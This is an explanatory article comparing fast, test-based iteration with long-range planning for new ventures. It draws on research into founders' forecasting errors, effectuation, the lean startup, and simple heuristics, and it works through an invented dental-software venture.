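# Fast iteration or long-range forecasting: which helps new ventures grow

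## Two ways for a new venture to decide

A new venture is a new firm, or a project meant to become one, with an unproven product or market. Its founders have to decide what to build, for whom, at what price and with how much money, mostly before they have customers to learn from. Some advisers tell them to study the market, forecast several years ahead, write a detailed plan and carry it out. Others tell them to try something small, change course based on what happens, and repeat this many times. Which advice leads to more growth in sales, staff or users?

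For most early decisions, the evidence tends to favour short rounds of cheap tests, especially when founders first work out why the business should succeed. Long-range forecasts are worthwhile when a venture has to spend heavily years before it can see a result, as a drug developer does. Nobody has shown that either method makes ventures grow faster in all conditions, and the people who give this advice are more confident than the data justify.

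In an invented example, a venture's founders have 400,000 euros and want to sell scheduling software to dental clinics. A full launch, with a finished product and a sales team, costs 300,000 euros. It brings in 2,000,000 euros if the product succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average, the launch makes money if the chance of success is above 15 per cent, since 15 per cent of 2,000,000 is 300,000. But the founders don't know the chance, and a failed launch would leave them with 100,000 euros, too little for a second try.

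If the founders only plan, they spend the first months estimating how many clinics there are, what those clinics pay now and how rivals will respond. They use the estimates to make a five-year forecast, choose the launch with the best expected return, spend the 300,000 euros and judge the result when sales come in. If they only experiment, they skip the forecast and show a rough version to a few clinics within weeks. They count how many will pay, then change the product or the price before the next round. They don't spend the 300,000 euros until the clinics' responses give them a reason to.

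Few real ventures match either description. The two types differ in how far ahead the founders look, how much analysis they do before a decision, and how often they revise it. Each of these can vary without the others.

| Venture | Looks ahead | Analysis before deciding | Revises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure planner | Five years | Months | After the launch, if at all |
| Pure experimenter | Weeks | Hours | Every few weeks |
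| Drug developer | Ten years or more | Years | After each clinical trial |
| Online shop that tests its prices | Weeks | Heavy statistics | Weekly |
| Founder with a fixed vision | A decade | Little | Almost never |

People who argue about planning often confuse how far ahead a venture forecasts with how long it analyzes a decision or how often it changes its plan. Even if five-year forecasts are usually wrong, a week of analysis may still be useful, and a founder can keep a ten-year aim while redrawing the plan every month.

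### Risk, uncertainty and the other terms

Under *risk*, the decider knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A payment company that has handled millions of card transactions knows roughly what share of next month's will be fraudulent, and can set its fees accordingly. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, the decider does not know the probabilities and sometimes not even the possible outcomes. The dental venture faces this kind of uncertainty because nobody has a record of a hundred similar launches from which to estimate its chance of success.

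In *Effectuation*, a 2024 restatement of a theory of how expert entrepreneurs decide, the management scholar Saras Sarasvathy illustrates Knight's distinction with urns and adds a case in between. If an urn holds fifty green and fifty red balls, the odds of drawing red are known. If it holds unknown numbers of unknown colours, a person can still learn the odds by drawing repeatedly. If it holds random objects of every kind, no number of draws helps, and Sarasvathy calls only this last case Knightian uncertainty. The distinction matters because a *test*, a cheap action taken to learn whether an assumption about the business is true, is like a draw from an urn. Founders can probably learn through repeated tests what dentists will pay for scheduling software, but they can't learn that way whether a company that doesn't exist yet will give the same software away in four years.

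The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a forecast reaches. A forecast of next month's sign-ups has a horizon of one month. *Why the Lean Start-Up Changes Everything* (Blank, 2013) describes a five-year forecast of income, profits and cash flow as typical of business plans. A *heuristic* is a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information. For example, the rule "Spend no more than 50,000 euros until ten clinics have paid" ignores the size of the market, the rivals and the expected return.

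A *feedback cycle* is one round of acting, measuring the result and adjusting. The dental founders complete one when they put a booking page in front of five clinics, count appointments for two weeks and fix whatever put patients off. A *commitment* is spending or a promise that the founders cannot easily undo, such as a three-year lease or the full launch, but not servers rented by the month. The harm from a bad forecast depends largely on commitments, because founders who can reverse a decision next week lose a week if it was wrong.

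### From Ansoff to the lean startup

The argument began with large companies. In 1965 Igor Ansoff, who had worked at the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation, published *Corporate Strategy*, and its popularity boosted the new practice of strategic planning. Three decades later Henry Mintzberg, a management professor at McGill University, wrote in *Rethinking Strategic Planning* that planning had "fallen from its exalted pedestal". His own criticism had contributed a good deal to that decline.

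Mintzberg and Ansoff had their best-known exchange in the *Strategic Management Journal*. In *The design school*, Mintzberg (1990) attacked the model behind almost all the advice in the field, in which the chief executive works out a complete strategy before anyone acts on it. He mainly criticised the separation of formulating a strategy from carrying it out, and the belief that managers can assess their company's strengths and weaknesses by conscious thought. Ansoff, whose work Mintzberg had placed in a neighbouring "planning school", replied in 1991. Puyt and Antoniou (2026), in *Perspectives in Strategy*, recount his answer that *Corporate Strategy* codified practical experience, and that a "holistic school" had since added the processes and capabilities a company needs to make a strategy work. Mintzberg responded with a rejoinder titled "Learning 1, Planning 0".

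Neither persuaded the other. Puyt and Antoniou call the question unresolved and think most organisations need both planning and learning. Mintzberg had written something similar in 1987, in a passage he quotes again in *Mike—you should have been here yesterday*, saying that strategy-making "walks on two feet, one deliberate, the other emergent". An emergent strategy is a pattern that forms from actions nobody planned as a whole. Mintzberg argued that a purely deliberate strategy leaves no room for learning and a purely emergent one leaves no control.

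Ansoff and Mintzberg were mostly arguing about companies that already had customers and sales records. *Causation and Effectuation* (Sarasvathy, 2001) considers the stage before either the firm or its market exists. Sarasvathy uses *causation* to mean choosing a goal, predicting, and then finding the means, and *effectuation* to mean starting with the means at hand, limiting losses and shaping the future with partners. A causal founder of the dental venture sets a target of 500 clinics and works out the money and staff it requires. An effectual founder starts with a sister who runs a clinic, a friend who writes software and some savings, and asks what could come of them. Effectual founders invest only what they can afford to lose and take on whichever partners commit real resources.

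Control can replace prediction. Sarasvathy's example is that someone who always carries an umbrella doesn't need a weather forecast. The 2024 restatement treats prediction and control as separate axes, which gives four strategies. Effectuation is low on prediction and high on control. "Lean" and "agile" methods belong with the adaptive strategies, which are low on both and rely on reacting quickly to events. The experimenter and the effectual founder both distrust forecasts, but the experimenter asks clinics what they want, while the effectual founder signs up one clinic as a partner and lets that deal help decide what the product will be.

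When in doubt, Sarasvathy's experts also treat the future as unpredictable. One of them argued that a founder who wrongly trusts a forecast is likely to suffer serious harm, whereas one who wrongly distrusts it will soon discover the mistake. This is a good argument where founders can discover the mistake quickly, but it doesn't justify skipping a forecast that takes only an afternoon, such as how many dental clinics the country has.

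The lean startup method was developed by entrepreneurs. Steve Blank, who had worked in eight technology start-ups before turning to teaching, was by 2003 running a course on "customer development", in which founders leave the office and test their assumptions with potential buyers. In 2004 Blank invested in a company founded by Eric Ries and Will Harvey, on condition that they take the course. Ries combined customer development with agile development, which means building software in short repeated rounds, and named the combination after Toyota's lean manufacturing. Blank has also credited discovery-driven planning, an earlier technique developed by Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan, according to the encyclopedia article *Lean startup*.

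Ries's 2011 book, *The Lean Startup*, supplied most of the vocabulary for fast iteration. Founders begin with their *leap-of-faith assumptions*, the riskiest parts of the plan, on which everything else depends. According to Best Writing's *The Lean Startup Summary*, the two most important are the value hypothesis (customers get something worthwhile from the product) and the growth hypothesis (new customers will keep finding it). Founders then follow the *build-measure-learn loop*, in which they build something, measure how customers respond, and use the result to decide what to do next. They build a *minimum viable product*, the version that lets them complete the loop once with the least effort and development time. It may lack features that later prove essential, but it has to produce a measurable result, which can take extra work.

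*Building the Minimum Viable Product* (Ries, 2024) presents the minimum viable product as a cross between perfecting a product before release and releasing early and often. Ries estimates that most entrepreneurs will have to ship something about an eighth as robust as they would like. Ries learned this from experience at IMVU, the company he founded with Harvey. In a passage that the writer Derek Sivers reproduces, Ries recalls that the team spent its early months adding features and fixing bugs before it discovered that its strategy was flawed, and he asks whether it could have learned this sooner with far less work.

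Blank's standard example is Blue River Technology. Two Stanford students wanted to build robotic mowers for commercial grounds. They talked to more than 100 customers in ten weeks and learned that golf courses, their first target, did not value the machine, but that farmers badly wanted a way to kill weeds without chemicals. The founders *pivoted*, or made a major change in whom they served and what they offered, and built and tested a prototype within another ten weeks. Nine months later they had more than $3 million of venture funding.

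Blank calls the five-year plan "generally fiction" and almost always a waste of time, but his objection is more to its timing than to planning itself. In his scheme, a start-up first searches for a business model that works, then builds a formal organisation to execute it. Perry, Chandler and Markova (2012) explain in *Entrepreneurial Effectuation* that Sarasvathy expects a similar shift, with founders reasoning effectually at first and causally later, when the firm and its market have become more predictable. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when to switch. Fast iteration also has drawbacks, including shallow knowledge of customers, burnout and a lack of long-term strategic thinking, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Experimental Approaches*, a review of 37 articles by Omidmand and Ataei (2026).

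### Why the question is hard to study

Most ventures fail, and that alone makes comparisons weak. Blank cites a failure rate of 75 per cent from research by Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School, though the figure depends heavily on how failure is defined. If that rate is right, a method that raised survival from 25 to 30 per cent would be valuable. But with 100 ventures using the method and 100 not using it, chance alone would shift the gap between the groups by about six percentage points either way, so the gain would usually go undetected. A researcher would need roughly 1,250 ventures in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

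Growth is even harder to compare between groups, because a few ventures account for much of it. Suppose twenty founders learn to test their ideas, and nineteen end up with five employees each while the twentieth has 400. The group's average is about 25. If that one founder had been in the comparison group instead, the conclusion would reverse.

Successful ventures are more likely to be written about. Blue River appeared in Blank's article because it raised money, and students who interviewed 100 customers and found nothing are less likely to be featured. Raising money also isn't the same as growing. After it was funded, Blue River still expected to need another nine months to get a commercial product ready. Stories about planning have the same problem. A Harvard teaching case presented Honda's capture of the American motorcycle market as brilliant strategy, but Mintzberg told Puyt and Antoniou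 that this account did not hold up once the management writer Richard Pascale interviewed the executives. Pascale's version, though, relies on what the winners remembered years later. So many theorists have drawn lessons from Honda that Mair studied their interpretations in *Learning from Japan?*.

Sarasvathy's original research dealt with the problem of memory but not with survivorship bias, the error of learning only from those who succeeded. The experts spent two to four hours on ten typical decisions about an imaginary venture, thinking aloud as they worked, so they had little chance to tidy up their reasoning afterwards. To qualify, each needed at least ten years of full-time experience, several ventures and at least one public company. Of the 245 people who met these criteria, 45 agreed to take part. People with some failures could qualify, but people with only failures could not. Because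 the sample excluded founders who distrusted market research just as deeply and went broke, the study shows how successful entrepreneurs reason but not whether that reasoning made them successful. Comparisons were slow to follow. Perry and colleagues found 29 articles devoted to effectuation, 16 of which contained no data.

Founders also choose their own method, and their choice depends on things that themselves affect growth. Software is easy to test in rounds and can also grow fast, so readers of a survey may attribute growth to the testing when it came from the product. Most banks ask for financial projections, so an unusually large share of ventures with written plans will be seeking outside money. Ventures that are doing badly have more reason to pivot than those doing well, which can make pivoting look like the cause of their poor results.

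Researchers can remove this self-selection by assigning founders to groups at random. They teach one group a method, give the other different training or none, and compare the two later. Random assignment doesn't address the unequal outcomes, and founders can still ignore what they were taught.

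## How well ventures' results can be forecast

The value of a five-year plan depends on how accurate its sales forecasts are likely to be. Founders usually forecast sales badly even three months ahead. They cause some of the error themselves, and could remove part of it in under a minute by looking up their past sales. The rest comes from unpredictable changes in sales, and it grows quickly as they forecast further ahead.

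### How error grows with distance

Suppose the dental venture now takes 10,000 euros a month from clinics, and its sales tend to grow by 5 per cent a month. Actual months scatter around that trend, because a chain of clinics signs up or a rival cuts its price. Let these random shocks have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, so that about two months in three land within 20 per cent of what the trend implies. (The percentages in this example are in logarithms, which makes a rise and a fall of equal size cancel out.)

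A shock has a lasting effect on sales, since a clinic that signs up this month will probably still be paying next year. The shocks therefore accumulate, although good months offset some of the bad ones. If the shocks are independent, their variances add up, and the standard deviation after *h* months is 20 per cent times the square root of *h*, or 69 per cent after 12 months and 120 per cent after 36. A range that contains the result 95 per cent of the time extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast. Converted back from logarithms, that distance becomes a factor by which to multiply or divide the forecast, about 1.5 at one month, 3.9 at 12 and 10.5 at 36.

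These factors assume that the founders know the trend. More realistically, their estimate of monthly growth has a standard deviation of, say, 5 points, so the true trend could easily be zero or 10 per cent. A wrong trend pushes every month's forecast in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel, and their total grows in proportion to *h* instead of the square root of *h*. The total variance is then 0.20² × *h* + 0.05² × *h*².

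| Months ahead | Central forecast, euros a month | Factor if the trend is known | Factor if the trend is uncertain | 95% range if the trend is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,500 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7,000 to 15,700 |
| 12 | 18,200 | 3.9 | 6 | 3,000 to 110,000 |
| 36 | 60,500 | 10.5 | 69 | 870 to 4.2 million |

Nobody can decide how many people to hire in three years' time from a range that runs from 870 euros to 4.2 million.

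After 16 months, the uncertain trend in this example causes more error than the shocks. A venture also needs 16 months of sales records to estimate its trend to within 5 points, because the standard error of the estimate is the 20 per cent shock size divided by the square root of the number of months on record. As a rough rule, then, the unknown trend is the main problem once founders forecast further ahead than their records go back. Founders who haven't sold anything yet have no records and have to borrow a growth rate from other firms.

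Real sales don't follow the formula exactly. Some shocks reverse, as when a clinic pays an invoice a month late, so the range widens more slowly. The formula also leaves out events such as a large company giving the same software away, which makes its ranges too narrow. But it gives an idea of how well a very good forecaster could do. Founders who knew their trend exactly would forecast within a tenth of actual sales about 38 per cent of the time one month ahead and 12 per cent a year ahead.

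### Bias and noise

*Bias* is the average error of a set of forecasts, and *noise* is how much the individual errors vary around that average. If a founder's forecasts are always 20 per cent too high, they have bias but no noise, and anyone who knows this can correct them. A founder whose forecasts are 60 per cent too high half the time and 60 per cent too low the other half has no bias, but the forecasts are nearly useless.

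Forecasters are usually scored by the average of their squared errors, which equals the square of their bias plus the variance of their errors, a measure of noise. A founder whose forecasts are always 20 per cent too high scores 400, while an unbiased founder whose errors have a standard deviation of 60 percentage points scores 3,600. An investor who cuts every founder's forecast by a third may be correcting for the optimism that founders share, but this does not remove the noise.

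### Paid forecasts checked against payment records

In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) tested how well business owners predict their revenue. They worked with a payments company that serves over a million American businesses, and surveyed firms in ten waves between 2019 and early 2024. In each wave, owners predicted how much revenue they would take through that company over the next three months and the next twelve. The company's records later supplied the actual figures, so the results didn't depend on owners' memories. Owners whose three-month forecast was within 10% of the actual figure won a gift card, worth $25 at first and up to $400 in some later waves. The researchers paid out about $1.1 million in total.

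The study collected 18,060 forecasts from 6,594 firms, chosen to match the mix of sizes among American employers. The median firm had two employees and took in $72,000 a year. Founders or chief executives gave 94 per cent of the answers.

Only 18 per cent of the forecasts came within 10 per cent of actual revenue. In one wave, the researchers also asked owners how likely they were to win the prize, and the average answer was 63 per cent. When owners gave a lowest and a highest figure for the next three months, actual revenue fell outside that range 39 per cent of the time. The 53 economists who answered a separate survey had expected better forecasts, guessing that 47 per cent of owners would come within 10 per cent of actual revenue.

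The owners' forecasts were too optimistic by 16 per cent on average. Bloom and colleagues divide the gap between forecast and outcome by the average of the two, so a firm that forecasts 110 and sells 90 has an error of 20 per cent. The forecasts were too optimistic on average in all ten waves, before, during and after the pandemic, by between 4 and 35 per cent.

This shared optimism accounts for very little of the total error. Its square is 0.027, against an average squared error of 0.812, so if every owner had marked down the forecast by the same 16 per cent, about 97 per cent of the squared error would have remained. Some of that remaining error was not random, because some firms were optimistic year after year and others pessimistic. Among the 457 firms that answered at least eight times, average errors ran from 37 per cent too low at the tenth percentile to 51 per cent too high at the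 ninetieth. These tendencies explained 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Chance alone would produce a figure of about 11 per cent with some nine forecasts per firm, so the real share is smaller than 30 per cent but above zero. A firm's error in one wave also helped predict its errors more than two years later. Owners who kept a record of their own forecasts could have corrected for these tendencies.

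Two features of the study limit what it can show about new ventures. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the firms invited to a wave answered. All of them were already taking payments, so the study leaves out the many ventures that have a plan but no customers, whose forecasts are presumably worse. Owners forecast only the revenue that passed through one payments company, but this matters less, because average optimism was 15 per cent even among firms that took more than 99 per cent of their revenue that way.

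Bloom and colleagues paid only for accuracy at three months, and they don't give the share of twelve-month forecasts that came within 10% of the actual result. A firm's three-month and twelve-month errors had a correlation of 0.68, so owners who missed badly over a quarter tended to miss badly over a year. It is unclear from this study how much faster error grows in real firms than in the invented dental venture.

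### How much of the error founders could avoid

*Rationalizing entrepreneurs' forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2022), an earlier draft of the same study, has the fullest comparison of owners' forecasts with a rule that simply repeats the previous quarter's revenue. In this draft, 13 per cent of the owners' forecasts came within a tenth of actual revenue, while 15 per cent would have if the owners had used the rule. These figures cover only the first three waves and come from a sample with a deliberately large share of firms that had venture capital. In the 2025 version, the rule is also more accurate by about two percentage points.

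The difference is bigger in squared error, which was about 25 per cent lower for a rule that repeats last quarter's figure than for the owners' forecasts. In the draft, noise made up 92.7 per cent of the owners' squared error and bias 7.3 per cent, and the rule removed almost all the bias and a fifth of the noise. Owners know about coming orders, new products and the season, which the rule ignores, but their adjustments to last quarter's figure made their forecasts worse on average.

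But the rule also forecast poorly. It missed by more than a tenth 85 per cent of the time, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 0.81 in logarithms, which means being too high or too low by a factor of about 2.3. If the dental founders used the same rule, their typical error would be about a third on the same logarithmic scale. The invented venture is therefore easier to forecast than most of these firms, although a few firms with almost no sales in a quarter probably raise the average error considerably.

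Bloom and colleagues then tried to improve the forecasts in four randomised trials, giving some owners help or a reason to try harder.

| Trial | What the owners did | Share within a tenth | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past sales | Looked up the last three months' revenue before forecasting | Up 2.0 points, from 17.2% | Down 14% |
| Rewards | Could win anything from nothing to $400 | Up 0.9 points per $100 | No clear change |
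| Training | Practised on up to ten hypothetical firms | No clear change | No clear change |
| Scenarios | Gave their lowest to highest outcomes before the forecast | No clear change | No clear change |

Looking up past sales added about 45 seconds to the survey. The payments company shows every customer these figures on a free dashboard, yet in the 2022 draft only a third of owners could state their revenue for the previous three months to within 10%. The other two-thirds would find it hard to forecast the next quarter without that figure.

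Owners took more care with their forecasts when offered money. They spent about 50 seconds on the forecast with no reward and about 110 with a reward of $300 or more. With rewards above $200, their average optimism almost vanished, which suggests that many owners know they are being hopeful and can stop when it could lose them money. But optimism was a small part of the error, and a $400 prize raised the share of winners by only about 3.6 percentage points.

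The training result is more puzzling. After each practice forecast, owners saw a suggested answer that put about half the weight on the last quarter and a sixth on each of the three quarters before it. By the tenth hypothetical firm, their errors were about half as large as at the start. Yet they forecast their own revenue no better than untrained owners did, perhaps because they believed their own firm was a special case. The economists had expected training and scenarios to help most.

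None of these gains lasted. By the next wave, owners who had looked up their past sales were forecasting no better than the rest, even though the researchers estimated that looking them up had earned owners the equivalent of $500 an hour in extra prizes. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, arguing that owners who think they already forecast well see no reason to check. In the 2022 draft, the owners who rated their own forecasting most highly made the largest errors on the practice exercise.

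In *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022) used a 13-month trial of about 1,000 Utah firms to test two ways of reducing overconfidence. Owners in the comparison group overestimated their revenue growth for the next month by 5 per cent. Repeated every month, that error would make a sales forecast 80 per cent too high after one year and nearly six times the actual figure after three. Among firms at least seven years old, the median overestimate was still 4 per cent.

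One group of owners received a monthly reminder of their past forecasting errors. Owners in the comparison group remembered their errors as smaller than they were, and the median owner recalled an error of zero. The reminder prevented this misremembering but did not remove the overconfidence. Yang and colleagues found that reminded owners began to blame outside events for the shortfall, which let them accept the record and stay optimistic. A different group completed a structured exercise each month, first writing down a theory of what made their business distinctive and then testing hypotheses drawn from it. Owners who put more effort into the testing became less prone to overestimate. Those who put more into the theory overestimated more, though they also became less sure of their own precision. The researchers measured effort by the length of the written answers, which is a rough measure,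 and the paper is preliminary. Still, it suggests that feedback improves a founder's forecasts only if the founder can tell what caused the error.

### Founders' forecasts of survival and growth

The owners in these trials already had customers. *Are Individuals Entering Self-Employment Overly Optimistic?* (Cassar, 2010) studied people who were still setting up a firm and found that they overestimated the chance that it would start trading. Those whose firms did start trading had also expected more sales and staff than they got.

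Cassar wanted to know whether planning makes this better or worse. Psychologists call forecasting from the details of one's own case the *inside view*. The dental founders take it when they estimate sales from the number of clinics they expect to visit, the share that will sign and the fee each will pay. The *outside view* starts from a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome among comparable past cases. The founders would take it by asking how many of the last hundred software ventures reached the same sales. A spreadsheet of projected income draws attention to the steps by which the plan succeeds and usually leaves out setbacks such as a supplier's bankruptcy. Cassar therefore expected people who prepared projected financial statements to be more optimistic about sales, and they were.

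The spreadsheets may not have caused the optimism. The most hopeful founders may have been the most willing to do the work, and those who wanted a bank loan had a reason to make the figures look good. But the finding does show that founders with detailed projections don't necessarily have a more realistic view of sales than those without.

Founders' optimism is easier to correct than an inability to predict which firms will survive. If founders on average put their chance of surviving five years at 80 per cent and the true rate is 50, an investor can subtract 30 points from each forecast and still use the forecasts to choose between ventures, provided that founders who say 90 per cent survive more often than those who say 70. *Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival* (Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen, 2014) used data on people starting firms in the United States and on start-ups in Finland.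 Founders in both countries were too optimistic, and their forecasts barely distinguished the firms that survived from those that closed. Correcting for optimism would therefore not have made the forecasts much use for choosing between ventures.

Hyytinen and colleagues also asked founders about a typical venture's chances. About a quarter gave no estimate. Among those who did, the estimates were less overoptimistic. It takes a founder a minute to ask how similar firms usually do, and a founder who doesn't know can look up the figure.

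Unlike some studies, *Forecast Rationality in Small Firms* (Cassar and Gibson, 2007), which followed a large sample of small firms over time, found no general tendency for managers to overestimate revenue. Instead, their forecasts were too extreme and relied too heavily on past growth. If a firm grew by 60 per cent last year and similar firms usually grow by 10, the best forecast for next year is somewhere between the two, but a manager who extrapolates will forecast 60. After a bad year, extrapolating makes forecasts too pessimistic, so the errors can average out to zero across many firms.

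The disagreement with Cassar's later study probably has to do with who is forecasting, since small firms with a trading history know more than people who haven't opened yet. The 2025 data from Bloom and colleagues point the same way. In the comparison group for their past-sales trial, firms with sales above $100,000 a year had an average bias of almost exactly zero. Their average squared error was less than half that of the whole sample, and about 25 per cent came within a tenth of the actual figure. The firms with the lowest sales are both the most optimistic and the hardest to forecast, and new ventures start out among them. Firms with more employees also forecast more accurately, but they were no less optimistic.

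### Judges, mentors and language models

In one study, outside forecasts predicted little about how ventures would do, even though outsiders have no stake in the idea and have seen many others fail. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (David McKenzie and Dario Sansone, 2019) compared three kinds of forecast for entrants to a business plan competition in Nigeria. Judges' scores for the plans had no correlation with survival, staff, sales or profits three years later. Simple statistical models did a little better, using facts such as the founder's age, gender and ability, and the sector of the business. Machine learning brought no noticeable improvement over the simple models.

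In *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), Erin Scott, Pian Shu and Roman Lubynsky studied a mentoring programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mentors read short summaries of early ventures and said which ones interested them. In sectors that depend on research, such as life sciences and energy, the ventures that attracted more interest were more likely to reach the market. There was no such link in consumer products and software. An expert can judge from a summary whether a chemical process is likely to work, but not whether people will like an app. The dental founders would probably learn more from asking dentists than from asking a panel of experts to rate their idea.

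For *VCBench* (2025), Rick Chen and colleagues gave nine language models anonymised profiles of founders, drawn from a set of 9,000, and asked which had gone on to build a very large company. Roughly 1.9 per cent of founders in the market do so. The most precise model's picks succeeded more than six times as often, a better record than that of leading venture capital firms. The researchers removed identifying details because the models may have seen some of these founders in their training data, but a model could still recognise a founder with a distinctive career.

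Even a success rate six times 1.9 per cent, or about 11 per cent, means that nearly nine picks in ten fail. Such forecasts are useful to an investor who backs a hundred ventures, because a few very large successes pay for the rest. But a founder has one venture, and cannot tell from a forecast of a 12 per cent chance of success, instead of 2, how many clinics will subscribe next year or how many people to hire.

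### Whether better forecasters run better firms

In the data from Bloom and colleagues, the firms of owners who forecast more accurately were larger, grew faster, were more likely to survive and scored higher on a measure of management practices. About three quarters of owners also said forecasts were among the top three factors in at least one decision, such as how many hours to work or how much to spend on materials.

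The causation could easily run the other way, because growth makes a firm easier to forecast. A firm with a thousand customers gains and loses a few each month and its total hardly changes, while a firm with five customers can lose a fifth of its revenue when one leaves. A steady market would also help a firm survive and make its results easier to forecast, even if its owner never acted on a forecast.

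In the 2022 draft's practice exercise, every owner forecast the same hypothetical firms, so the task was the same for everyone. The owners who did well on it also ran larger, better-managed and faster-growing firms. Differences in how steady their own sales were can't explain this link, but general ability can, since someone who reads a chart of past revenue well is probably good at other parts of running a business.

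In the 2025 version, the researchers used their own trials to help test whether accurate forecasting itself improves a firm's results. The trials randomly selected some owners to look up their past sales or to have a chance of winning a large prize. Those owners forecast slightly better for reasons unrelated to how well they ran their firms, so if accuracy itself helps, their firms should have done better over the following year. The estimates for sales, growth, productivity and survival were all in that direction, but none was distinguishable from zero. For sales, the estimated effect was a quarter of the size of the plain correlation, and its standard error was more than twice as large as the estimate. The trials changed accuracy too little to support a firm answer, and the researchers warn against relying on the result. The improvement also applied to only one forecast and had disappeared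 by the next wave, so it would be surprising if it had changed a year's sales.

A simulation of 5,000 firms was used to estimate the cost of bad forecasts. The firms decided how much capital to hold by predicting their own productivity, with errors like those in the survey. They held 16 per cent more capital and earned 14 per cent less profit on each unit of it than firms that forecast as well as the available information allowed. These results depend on the assumptions that firms act on their forecasts and that changing the amount of capital is expensive, which leaves an optimistic firm stuck for a while with equipment it doesn't need. A venture with few commitments would lose much less from the same bad forecast.

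## When simple rules and fast decisions beat detailed analysis

When data are scarce, a rule that ignores some information can be more accurate than a careful estimate. For example, assuming that revenue would match last quarter's beat business owners' forecasts. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out when to expect this. Speed is a separate matter, because a team can look at a lot of information and still decide quickly.

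### Four sales channels and three months of data

Suppose the dental founders sell through phone calls, trade fairs, search adverts and a dental supplier who recommends the software. They want to know each channel's monthly return, in euros per 100 euros spent. The true returns, which they can't see, are 8, 10, 10 and 12. They have three months of readings, which vary by chance around the true returns with a standard deviation of 12, so a channel that returns 10 will often show 22, or a loss of 2, in a given month.

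The founders could average each channel's three monthly readings separately. These estimates have no bias, because good and bad luck would cancel out over many repetitions. But the founders have only one set of readings, and the variance of a three-month average is 144 / 3, or 48. With no bias, the mean squared error is also 48, so the typical error is about 7 euros, which is larger than the 4-euro gap between the best and worst channels.

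They could instead average all twelve readings and use that figure for every channel. This is a heuristic, since it ignores which channel a reading came from. Its variance is 144 / 12, or 12. It is also biased, because its expected value is 10 for every channel, which is wrong by 2 for two of them. The average squared bias is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) / 4, or 2, so the mean squared error is 12 + 2, or 14.

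More data reduce the variance but not the bias. After *n* months the separate averages have an error of 144 / *n* and the shared average has an error of 2 + 36 / *n*. These errors are equal at 54 months, so the founders would need more than four and a half years of records before the separate averages were more accurate. If the true returns were 4, 10, 10 and 16, the squared bias would be 18 and the separate averages would be more accurate after 6 months.

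| Months of data | Separate averages | Shared average, returns 8, 10, 10, 12 | Shared average, returns 4, 10, 10, 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 48 | 14 | 30 |
| 6 | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| 12 | 12 | 5 | 21 |
| 54 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 18.7 |

Tripling the gaps between the channels cuts the number of months needed to a ninth, and doubling the standard deviation of the random monthly variation quadruples it. The calculation also assumes that the true returns stay constant for 54 months, and in a new market they probably won't.

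The shared average can't rank the channels, though, and the founders may have to choose one. If they put all their money into the channel with the highest three-month average, they will pick the true best about 36 per cent of the time and the true worst about 16 per cent. They will earn about 10.4 on average, compared with 10 if they split the money equally. So even very poor estimates help a little, as long as switching is free. But the size of the estimate is misleading. The leading channel will show an average return of about 17, mostly through luck, and founders who hire two salespeople on that basis will be disappointed.

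The founders can beat both methods by starting from the shared average and moving part of the way towards each channel's own average. With true returns of 4, 10, 10 and 16 and three months of data, moving a third of the way gives a mean squared error of 24, against 30 for the shared average and 48 for the separate averages. With returns of 8, 10, 10 and 12, the best move is about a twentieth of the way, which is hardly worth making. The right fraction depends on how much the channels truly differ, which the founders have to guess. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of bias in machine learning, points out that bias helps only in comparison with the alternatives. A method with the same variance and less bias would be better.

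### Tests on data the rule has not seen

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, divide a prediction's error into squared bias, variance and random noise in the outcome itself, which no method can remove. If the dental founders predicted next month's reading instead of the true return, this noise would add 144 to the error of each method, bringing the totals to 192 and 158. The simple rule's error would still be lower, but by 18 per cent instead of 71.

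The psychologists' evidence comes from 20 data sets. In each, the researchers used several methods to predict which of two things scored higher on some measure. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as writing scores. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Multiple regression calculated a separate weight for each cue. *Tallying* weighted all cues equally and counted how many favored each option. *Take-the-best* checked the cues in order of reliability and chose based on the first one that differed between the two options. A dental founder using take-the-best to choose which of two clinics to call would start with the most reliable cue, such as whether a clinic already pays for software. If only one does, the founder calls that one and ignores the other cues.

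In the original 1999 tests, regression came first on the data used for fitting but last on new data. It had *overfitted*, which means that it treated accidents in the sample as lasting patterns. On new data, take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time, tallying 69 and regression 68. The differences are small, but take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues and the other two used 7.7. Experienced decision theorists who heard about the test had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

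Tallying tends to do well when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are no more than ten cases for each cue, and when the cues overlap. Founders with thirty customers and six facts about each are in that position. Take-the-best can fail even when it has no bias. On an artificial data set that Gigerenzer and Brighton built to meet that condition, it predicted less accurately than a more laborious version that allowed for the overlap between cues. The difference came almost entirely from variance. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011), a reply to Gigerenzer and Brighton, disputes their claim that most people use such rules, but founders can adopt a rule whether or not other people use it.

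A simple rule can work with very little data. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann calculated how fast a person learns which way a single cue points. Suppose that in 80 per cent of pairs of clinics, the one with more dentists is the keener buyer. A founder who has seen just one pair and expects the same pattern in the next will be right about 68 per cent of the time. After three pairs the figure is about 74 per cent, and more data cannot raise it above 80. Even in the worst case, a founder who has seen one pair reaches 83 per cent of the best accuracy the cue allows. Founders can often guess the direction from common sense, without any data.

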